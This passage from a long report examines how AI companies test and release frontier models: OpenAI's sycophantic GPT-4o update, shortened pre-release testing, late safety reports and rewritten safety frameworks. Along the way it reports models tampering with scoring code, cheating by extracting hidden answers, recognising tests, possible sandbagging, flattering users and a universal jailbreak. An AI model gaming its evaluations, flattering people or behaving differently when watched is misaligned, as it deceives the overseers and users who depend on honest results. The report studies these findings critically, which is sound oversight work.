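OpenAI gave the user figures far too much weight. It had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, then used the same kind of rating to help judge whether the model was ready. A model trained to please people will score well when the test is whether people are pleased, so the trial was unlikely to expose the fault. Only the expert testers were judging the model by something other than user approval, which made their vague unease more informative than it seemed. Testers probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little. But OpenAI could have investigated further when the testers and the figures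 disagreed, and a day spent reading the model's answers to angry or upset people might have been enough to find the fault.

This failure differed from the one in 2024, when the launch date limited how much evidence testers could collect and the obvious remedy was more time. In 2025 there was a warning before launch, and OpenAI's account mentions no deadline. Running the same user trial for more weeks would probably have produced more approval. The testers needed enough authority for their doubts to delay a launch while someone investigated. Of the seven ways a review can weaken, this comes closest to overruling the reviewer, although OpenAI does not report that any tester asked for a delay.

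Almost everything known about the decision comes from OpenAI, whose leaders had an interest in making the warnings seem weak. The phrase "slightly off" may summarize what the testers wrote fairly, or it may understate it. But the company admitted that it had the warning and chose to launch anyway, which it could easily have left out, so the main outline is probably reliable.

### The withdrawal and the promise

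OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days and by Sunday 27 April knew that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. This reduced the worst effects without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

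This supports the developers' argument that use reveals what tests miss, which OpenAI made itself. The company could recover quickly because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version. But the A/B test also involved real use, and its results had wrongly favored the update. Release to everyone, including people who had come to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, exposed the fault. OpenAI admitted that this kind of use had not been a primary focus.

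OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to spot checks and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Most importantly, it committed to blocking launches over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". If that rule had applied in April, the testers with doubts would have had a real chance of stopping the update.

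It is hard to establish whether OpenAI has kept this promise. The multi-turn results in the GPT-5 system card indicate that within months it was publishing tests closer to how people use ChatGPT, though those results concern harmful requests, not flattery. In 2026 it also paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model misbehaved in ways that tests had missed. This shows that OpenAI will stop a model over its behaviour, but in that case it was responding to failures during use. The 2025 promise concerned a harder case, in which the figures look good, a few testers have doubts and the model has not yet done anything wrong in public. No publicly documented launch seems to show OpenAI holding back a model in those circumstances.

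OpenAI may have kept its promise even though there is no known example of it doing so. If testers' doubts delayed an update, customers would get it later, and the company would have little reason to explain why. The wording of the promise also makes it harder to check. OpenAI said that it would "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch", but it did not say who would give that approval or whether an executive could give it over testers' objections.

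## o3 and the move to shorter, more automated testing

On 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI began rolling out the flattering update to GPT-4o, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. Eight people, including OpenAI staff and outside testers, told the newspaper about the cut. OpenAI was about to release o3, a model that reasons through a problem at length in writing before it answers. The company replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may well be true, but the faster tests may not find the same dangers.

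### The complaints and OpenAI's reply

GPT-4 was tested for six months, while o3's testers had only days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarizes another article. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that OpenAI sometimes gave testers less than a week, and quotes a current tester as saying that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less". The sources attribute the rush to competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

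Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) reports that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing. A test lasting a few days would presumably have missed them. But GPT-4 was also much less familiar to its testers, who had to work out what to ask. A team that already had those questions might find the same abilities in an afternoon.

Comparing six months with a few days may also exaggerate the change, because a model can have several testing periods at once. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing times that companies and evaluators have made public. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and then spot-checked it. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before launch, but did not state how long each of them had the model. Someone could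 fairly describe GPT-4o's testing as lasting either months or days, because outside testers began attacking early versions about ten weeks before launch, while the catastrophic-risk tests took a single week.

The Financial Times also reported two complaints about the kind of testing. The first concerned fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. To find out how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a tester can fine-tune it on specialist biology and see how much better it gets. OpenAI had committed to tests of this kind but had run them only on older, less capable models. Its safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model from earlier in 2025, mentioned a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for any newer model.

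OpenAI also tested checkpoints and then released a later version. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no common standard required fine-tuning, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. This defence is reasonable for testing checkpoints, if someone reruns a sample of the tests on the final model to confirm that little has changed. It is weaker for fine-tuning, because faster automated testing doesn't explain why OpenAI ran the test on GPT-4o but not on the more capable models that followed.

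### How long outside testers have had

o3 came out the following week, with a smaller model called o4-mini. It was the first launch under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, and the Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither model reached the High threshold in any area.

According to OpenAI's system card for o3, METR had 15 days to test earlier checkpoints of both models and saw some of the company's internal results. In that time, METR found that o3 tampered with the scoring software in five of 24 attempts at a task to make a piece of code run faster, for instance by altering the timer. METR did not think that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but it could not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides what it can do, because this might not be visible in the model's answers. More days with the same access would not have solved that problem, because METR needed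 to read the model's internal reasoning.

OpenAI also gave early access to two other testing organisations, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and to government institutes in the US and Britain, but did not say how long each had to test. The table gives some of the testing times in miclchen's list.

| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
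| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures do not show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew after the Financial Times report, and METR wrote that it received GPT-5 four weeks before release. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell. All the periods are shorter than the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. Many companies and testers disclose no dates, so the list may not be typical.

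In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, without saying how many days it had for testing. METR had far better access than it had for o3, including the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards and the model's raw reasoning. It still could not reliably measure the model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

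METR fell back on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. With more time, METR might have been able to repair the tasks and rerun them. But it worried more that future models might learn to misbehave without getting caught, and it thought nobody could check for this in an ordinary pre-release test because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

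According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. It sometimes asks outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat its tests. For gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI ran the expensive fine-tuning itself and spent several weeks taking recommendations from assessors. Some of those recommendations changed the final procedure. This partly answers the complaint about fine-tuning, and such tests matter most for downloadable models because anyone can retrain them.

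OpenAI did not promise assessors a minimum number of days for testing, and its contracts require them to get written approval before publishing. METR said that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report had not changed any conclusions, but that the company could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

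### What a short test leaves out

When developers shorten testing, they usually cut trials with human experts first. In an uplift trial, researchers give people a difficult task, such as planning a laboratory procedure, and measure how much the model helps them. They have to recruit the participants, give them time to work and find specialists to mark the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model did better than its predecessor across a range of biology tests. In an expert trial, however, it was slightly less helpful to the participants, and critical errors were slightly more common in their plans. Without the trial, Anthropic would have had a misleading picture of how useful the model was to someone doing the work.

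Testers who stop early are also likely to underestimate a model, because they have less time to find abilities it doesn't show at first. A model's score depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance compared with the standard one. Finding such improvements takes trial and error. When METR tested o1-preview in 2024, small changes to its scaffold brought substantial gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR could not confidently say how capable the model was.

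Detecting rare behaviour takes many runs. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of attempts, roughly the rate at which METR caught o3 cheating. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 21% for 24 attempts. A tester needs around 300 attempts for a 95% chance. Many attempts can run at once, so the limit is often money rather than time, but someone still has to recognise the cheating. In the month after Opus 4.6's release, Anthropic lowered several of the model's published scores, each by less than one percentage point, because a better detection system found cheating that the first had missed.

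Finally, a company needs time to fix a fault and have somebody check the repair. Before GPT-5.5's release in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the institute could not verify the final version. The article did not explain why, so a shortage of time may not have been the cause.

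### What automation can and cannot replace

Automated testing can cover a wide range of cases. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran about 2,400 automated investigations, in which an earlier Claude model tried to provoke bad behaviour and graded the result. In a separate audit, it launched 20 AI investigators at a time, had a model propose new lines of inquiry from their findings, and repeated this about 50 times. The audit helped show that Opus 4.6 reliably refused plain requests for illegal drug recipes but sometimes answered the same requests when they were written in technical notation. A human team could hardly have tried so many variations in a few weeks.

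Interpreting the results is harder to automate. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic's staff tested their methods on models that researchers had deliberately made dangerous. Scores alone did not always distinguish these from models that were merely unreliable, so people had to read the transcripts.

Automated tests also become less useful as models improve. Opus 4.6 did so well on Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that they could no longer track progress. Its scores on AI research tests had also roughly reached the level below which Anthropic could easily rule out dangerous skill. The company therefore relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could fully replace a junior researcher. An automated test can save reviewers weeks while models score well below its limit, but once models reach that limit, reviewers have to rely on their own judgement and someone has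 to build a harder test.

Anthropic also disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix faults "under time pressure". It warned that, under such tight deadlines, teams may accept code they do not fully understand. Suppose a test crashes the night before a deadline, and the model suggests a fix that also discards some of its own failed runs. A tired engineer might accept the fix without noticing the discarded runs.

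The company did not think this had been a significant risk with Opus 4.6, partly because it considered dangerous hidden goals unlikely in a model trained by its current methods. It had also found no evidence of such goals, but this reason is somewhat circular because the model had helped to repair some of the tests. The UK institute's separate tests are more reassuring. The institute found no attempts to sabotage safety research, though it had only three working days and warned that a model might behave well because it recognised a test.

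*Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR investigation based on internal documents, reports that Meta planned to automate much of the release decision itself, which people still made at Anthropic. The plan covered new features and updates for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, not the release of frontier models, and up to 90% of risk assessments would be automatic. Previously, a product team could not launch an update until human assessors approved it. Under the new process, the team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements that the team then confirms it has met. Humans review the project if the team judges that it involves new risks or if the team wants more feedback.

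Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed it was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, supported using AI to cut duplicated work, as long as people checked it. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, pointed out that the company judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch, and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking.

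Krieger's objection is the more serious, because the AI system relies on what the team tells it. A team that hasn't noticed a danger to children won't mention it in the questionnaire, and a better model wouldn't necessarily catch the omission. A human assessor might miss it too, but an assessor can ask questions that aren't on the form and has no launch target to meet. NPR described a plan that Meta was still putting in place, so its report is not evidence that the automated reviews have let through more harmful features.

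### Do the days matter?

There is a good argument for giving less weight to how long testing takes. A test that takes months to build may take only hours to run on the next model. If that model closely resembles the last one, repeating every expert trial would take up specialists' time and teach them little. Companies can also compare a new model with a more capable one. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, Anthropic concluded that the model did not exceed the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had already built, and that catastrophic risk remained low with current safeguards.

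Some testing has also moved earlier, so the last days before a launch may be a small part of the total. For GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, OpenAI introduced a blocking alignment evaluation before its own staff could use the model.

The argument works best for small updates, and o3 was not one. METR found that o3 was more capable than every other public model and ahead of the existing trend. Reused tests must also still work on the new model, and METR's tasks did not when GPT-5.6 Sol kept cheating on them. A comparison with a stronger model is weak evidence of safety if fewer people can use the stronger model, as with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was still keeping from the general public in April 2026.

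The number of days is therefore a poor measure of how much testing a company did but, as with GPT-4o, a better guide to whether testers could follow up a surprise. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. The model's output often included remarks that it was probably in a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would otherwise behave. Apollo expected that better experiments would take significant time to design, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without that independent check. It had some basis for going ahead, because it had studied the problem itself by suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test, and judged that this awareness improved the model's behaviour only modestly.

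## Models released before or without their safety reports

Outsiders learned from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of the model. Without a system card, they can rarely find out what testers did before a release. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and xAI each released a powerful model weeks before publishing a report on its safety tests, and OpenAI released another model with no system card. These companies had promised governments to be open about their testing, but the promises set no deadline for reports and left room to argue about which models they covered.

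### What the companies promised

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), several AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, voluntarily agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. Each report should cover the model's safety evaluations, its limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and adversarial testing results. Companies could withhold results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

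The commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and they give GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If this means the best models of July 2023, almost every major model since then needs a report. If it means the best models at the time of each release, a new model needs a report only when it is more powerful than everything already on the market, so a company that is always in second place never has to produce one.

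At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government. They agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part. They also promised "public transparency" about all this. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote an exception for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Companies were supposed to share such details with their home governments instead.

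The Seoul signatories accepted one deadline, for publishing the risk thresholds in their safety frameworks, and none for reports on individual models. Freshfields, a law firm, noted that the thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A company could therefore test a model thoroughly, publish nothing for two months and still claim to have kept its word. During that time, outsiders could not distinguish it from a company that had skipped the tests.

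### The releases and their dates

The table counts from the first day that people outside the company could use the model, even if only some customers had access.

| Model | First access | First safety report | Gap | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | Limited release, with a report to follow when access widened |
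| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | "Experimental" release |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Mid-April 2025 | No system card | – | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | None known |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days | None known |

Deep Research searches the web and writes long reports on what it finds. It ran on an early version of o3, two months before OpenAI released o3 itself. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reported that it scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, while the next best model listed scored 13%. Deep Research had some advantage because it could browse the web during the test, but OpenAI was plainly presenting it as an advance. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, regretted the lack of a system card "or even any brief discussion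 of red teaming", in a comment reproduced in *We’re in Deep Research*.

The day after the launch, OpenAI wrote in a note added to its announcement that it had tested the model, put it through governance reviews, and rated it Medium risk. It said it would publish a system card when subscribers to Plus, a cheaper plan, got access. Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI's framework then allowed a release, so outsiders had good reason to want the evidence.

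According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company finished its required tests before the launch, then did "further human probing and automated testing" of some risks before the wider release. The results are generally undated, so a reader cannot easily tell which of them OpenAI had when it launched the product on 2 February. Late reports have this drawback even when the company has done everything it promised, because they combine work from before and after the launch.

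Google's delay was about as long but affected many more people. Kavukcuoglu (2025) announced Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Gemini 2.5*, calling it both "experimental" and Google's most intelligent model. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said that Google had not published a safety report because the model was experimental, and that it had already run safety tests. By then, as TIME pointed out, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

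The first card, on 16 April, contained only a brief section on safety. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested that Google might not have finished testing, or that it might have finished and decided to hold back the results until the full release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). On 28 April, 34 days after the launch, Google added 17 pages detailing specific evaluations. It had found that the model's abilities had improved significantly in areas such as hacking, but not yet to a level it considered dangerous.

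Google said that it had completed its own tests before release, and no evidence contradicts this. But at least one outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, received the model only after 25 March, Google told TIME. The Seoul signatories had promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so Google probably kept to the wording of its commitment. Even so, the public was already using the model before the institute could find any dangers in it.

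### Grok 4 and xAI's missed deadline

Elon Musk's xAI signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones. It released Grok 4 without publishing a safety report and did not reply when Nolan asked whether one existed (*Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, 2025). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said it was unclear whether Grok had received any safety training, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. All three have ties to xAI or its competitors, so none is neutral, and a report published at launch would have settled much of the argument.

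The test results in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (August 2025) may not describe the model that people used in July. The results are for the versions "now available to our customers", and the card does not state when xAI ran the tests. Soon after the July launch, xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, would sometimes search for what Musk had said on the subject, and it changed the system prompt in response. That change could have affected the scores because, according to the card, the system prompt was xAI's main safeguard against deception and political bias and greatly reduced the number of harmful requests that Grok 4 answered.

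Some of the results would have been worth knowing earlier. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Grok 4 scored 60% or 71%, depending on the version, while human experts scored about 22%. xAI judged the overall risk of misuse to be low once it had added filters for biological and chemical weapons. The card does not give the date xAI switched those filters on.

xAI also missed the Seoul deadline for its safety framework. xAI (2025) dated its finished Risk Management Framework 20 August 2025, about six months after the French summit and the same date as the Grok 4 card. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the condition that a model must meet before deployment, which is to be dishonest on fewer than half of the questions in a test called MASK. This test measures how often a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has a reason to lie. Grok 4's rate was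 43%.

AI Lab Watch objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with misbehaviour that could cause a catastrophe. xAI published the limit and a passing score together, six weeks after customers received the model, so outsiders can't tell whether the company chose the limit before it knew the score.

### The letter to Google

On 29 August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter from British parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Journalists reported 60 signatories, and PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. The signatories accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and name the outside bodies that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

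The strongest accusation was about outside testers. Google had specifically promised to explain the role of governments, but when Fortune asked in April whether British or American government testers had examined the model, Google did not answer. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* found no testers named in the technical reports that followed. The accusation that the report was late is harder to support, because the commitments set no deadline. PauseAI itself accused Google only of violating "the spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment.

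In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, Nolan (2025) reported a Google spokesperson's reply that the company was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK institute. The reply was accurate but left out that the institute had received the model after its release. TIME obtained that detail and the names of three other testers, including Apollo Research. Google therefore disclosed who had taken part, but only five months after the launch and in answer to a journalist. Its statements to TIME and Fortune gave no timetable for future reports.

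### How a release falls outside the rule

Google and OpenAI each treated the first weeks of public use as coming before release, and by that definition neither of their 2025 reports was late. Google renamed its model "Preview" on 16 April and published the card that day, although PauseAI considered the Preview essentially the same as the Experimental model. OpenAI had promised its card for the day that Plus subscribers got Deep Research. The number of late reports therefore depends heavily on whether one accepts the companies' definition of release.

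There is a fair case for delaying the safety report on an experimental model if the trial is small, but Google's was not. Doshi said that Google releases experimental models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them before the production launch. A detailed report on a model that will change in a fortnight may be out of date before anyone reads it, and a trial with a few thousand users exposes few people to whatever the tests missed. The delay can also become permanent. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, only a footnote explaining that Google released it "as an experimental model only".

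OpenAI said GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because it was "not a frontier model", since o3 and o4-mini, released the same week, beat it on many benchmarks. This defines the frontier by the best current models, so the threshold rises as better ones come out. GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o in several respects, and according to OpenAI, paid graders preferred its websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. If the frontier in the White House text is GPT-4, the text almost certainly covered GPT-4.1.

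The comparison with o3 has some value, because OpenAI had judged that o3 did not reach the High threshold in any area, and a weaker model probably did not either. But comparing a model's abilities does not show how well its safeguards work. When OpenAI later brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it published some safety scores, which VentureBeat reported. On StrongReject, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, the model scored 0.23, lower than o3 and GPT-4o mini, though it scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts that people had written. The low StrongReject score may not matter much in practice, but customers who had built products on GPT-4.1 would have wanted to see it from the start.

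Companies also argue that an earlier or later report covers a model. Google promised in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to publish a detailed technical report only once per model family, after the family becomes generally available. Bankston worried that versions retrained for a special purpose, such as cybersecurity, would then never get separate results, even though retraining can change a model's behaviour considerably. OpenAI now covers some new models with addenda to existing cards. Its *Deployment safety* page lists GPT-6.1 Terra under an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. This is sensible if the addendum contains fresh tests of whatever has changed, and it gives readers much more than they got for GPT-4.1. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) described Grok 4.6 to European regulators as a retrained Grok 4.5, but still published a separate card with safety results for the new model.

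### Reporting in 2026

Two launches on 8 July 2026 show how much practice still varies. OpenAI announced GPT-Live, a voice model, and dated its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) the same day. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 that day, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026), but dated its card 14 July. That six-day gap is much shorter than the six weeks for Grok 4. The Grok 4.5 card states that its results come from the final version SpaceXAI deployed, unless otherwise noted.

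Anthropic usually publishes its safety reports on release day, and Google did so for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google's record is otherwise hard to check from its own list of model cards, which shows only the date of each card's latest version. The list gives 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but doesn't show when the first card appeared or that it was once missing. Laws in California and the European Union now add reporting duties to developers' voluntary promises.

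There is little evidence on Chinese developers. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, but METR did not include it among the twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025. When Barak criticised xAI, he named DeepSeek alongside Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as developers that usually publish cards. He works for a competitor and made the remark in passing, and he did not say how much DeepSeek's cards cover or whether they come out on time.

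Not all the reports have become thinner. Meta's 2025 card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and critics complained about both. OpenAI's cards have since gained material. OpenAI says its card for GPT-5.6 shows how scores change as the model spends more effort on a problem, and includes a forecast of how often the model will produce forbidden content in real use.

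SpaceXAI's reports have become longer, but their emphasis has shifted from safety to capabilities. The Grok 4 card was seven pages, nearly all of them about safety. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) runs to more than 20, and its "primary purpose" is to describe the model's capabilities. Almost ten of those pages cover coding, office work and similar skills, and the safety section is about as long as the entire Grok 4 card. In 2025 xAI said that Grok 4's knowledge of biology significantly exceeded that of human experts. A year later Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the virology test, within the range of Grok 4's two scores, although Grok 4 had been tested only on the text questions. SpaceXAI described the new model's knowledge as "solid but sub-threshold" and reported the virology score without giving the experts' score of 22% for comparison.

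## Safety rules rewritten before they took effect

A company that expects a model to fail one of its safety rules can change the rule before the release. When xAI published its limit on dishonesty alongside Grok 4's passing score, outsiders had no earlier version to compare it with. OpenAI and Anthropic make comparison easier, because they date each version of their safety frameworks and list what they changed. Both companies put off working out the safeguards for their most dangerous future models, and changed other rules as those models came closer.

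### Correction or erosion

Rules written in advance for a new technology will contain mistakes, so a company that never revised its framework would end up applying rules it knew to be wrong. A revision is a correction if it fixes a fault and leaves the public about as well protected as before, and an erosion if it mainly makes release easier. Companies present nearly all their revisions as corrections, so outsiders have to judge from what the new rule requires, when the company made the change, who approved it and how openly the company announced it.

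The new rule's requirements matter most in judging a rewrite. One way to check whether they are weaker is to look for a model that could be released under the new rule but not the old one. Such a model doesn't prove the change was wrong, because the old requirement may have been pointless, but the company should explain the change. A change made a week before a launch is also more suspicious than one made a year ahead, although staff often discover a rule's faults only when they first have to apply it.

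At OpenAI, the leaders who approve releases also approve changes to the safety framework. Anthropic's chief executive helps propose changes, but the board must approve them. A good announcement of changes includes what the company dropped as well as what it added, because readers can miss one deletion in a long list of improvements.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, four days after the Financial Times reported complaints about rushed testing and in the same week OpenAI released o3. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the revision concentrated on the most important risks and strengthened the requirements for safeguards. It did expand OpenAI's safety work in some areas, introducing Safeguards Reports and beginning the study of new dangers such as sandbagging.

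The clause on rivals could weaken OpenAI's safeguards the most. If OpenAI confirms that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own in that area. It may do so only if overall risk does not meaningfully rise, it publicly acknowledges the change, and it stays more protective than the rival and shares information to show this.

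The reasoning rests on marginal risk, the danger that one company adds to what already exists. Suppose a rival has posted a model online that will help anyone make a chemical weapon. A filter on ChatGPT would then inconvenience honest chemists and hardly slow down someone trying to make a weapon. But because OpenAI only has to stay more protective than the careless rival, its minimum depends on what that rival does rather than on how much protection the danger requires. Two companies with this clause could each stay slightly more protective than a reckless third and end up far less protective than when they started. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

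OpenAI may not need the clause. When the SAG decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it already considers other companies' dangerous models and how well those companies protect them. This is part of the ordinary review, which doesn't require OpenAI to announce that a rival's weak safeguards affected the result.

Of the changes in version 2, the new treatment of fine-tuning looks most like a weakening of the rules. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models but had done so only for older ones. Under version 2, testers choose methods that match the access attackers will have, and OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of a method for models that people can download. A model that stays on OpenAI's servers can therefore pass without a fine-tuning test. A footnote adds that if a model is below the High threshold, fine-tuned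 versions of it normally need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe their abilities have increased sharply.

A sensible argument for this is that an attacker who can't retrain a model can't use whatever retraining would bring out. OpenAI also treats letting customers fine-tune a model as a change that may require a new review. But if the newspaper described the old commitment correctly, OpenAI responded in the week of a major launch to a complaint about a missing test by dropping the requirement for that test. None of the 12 entries in the framework's change log mentions fine-tuning.

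OpenAI was more open about removing persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do, from the risks it tracks. Under version 2, a tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions. It would rely instead on its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

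Those restrictions and investigations mostly deal with misuse by customers, whereas a bad result in a tracked category can delay a launch. Nine days after dropping persuasion as a tracked category, OpenAI began rolling out the flattering update to GPT-4o. A test designed around political propaganda probably would not have caught the flattery, but the update was a bad influence on people even though no customer broke the rules.

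OpenAI had a real reason to use more automated tests, because it could now sometimes improve a model without a major new training run. If the automated scores stay low enough, the SAG can clear a model without involving human experts, who check only periodically that the tests still measure the right things. A faulty test could therefore affect several releases before anyone noticed. OpenAI also dropped its "low" and "medium" ratings because they played no practical part in its work. Outsiders lost a useful signal, since a "medium" rating had meant that a model was approaching the limit.

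### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It organised the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more dangerous. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) said it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it understood the dangers better.

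The central promise was to stop if safeguards fell behind. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to keep the risks acceptable.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, a research organisation, traces an exception in a footnote through the first two versions of Anthropic's policy. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. OpenAI added its own clause six months later, which was stricter in one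 respect because it applied only if a rival had already built the dangerous model.

### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

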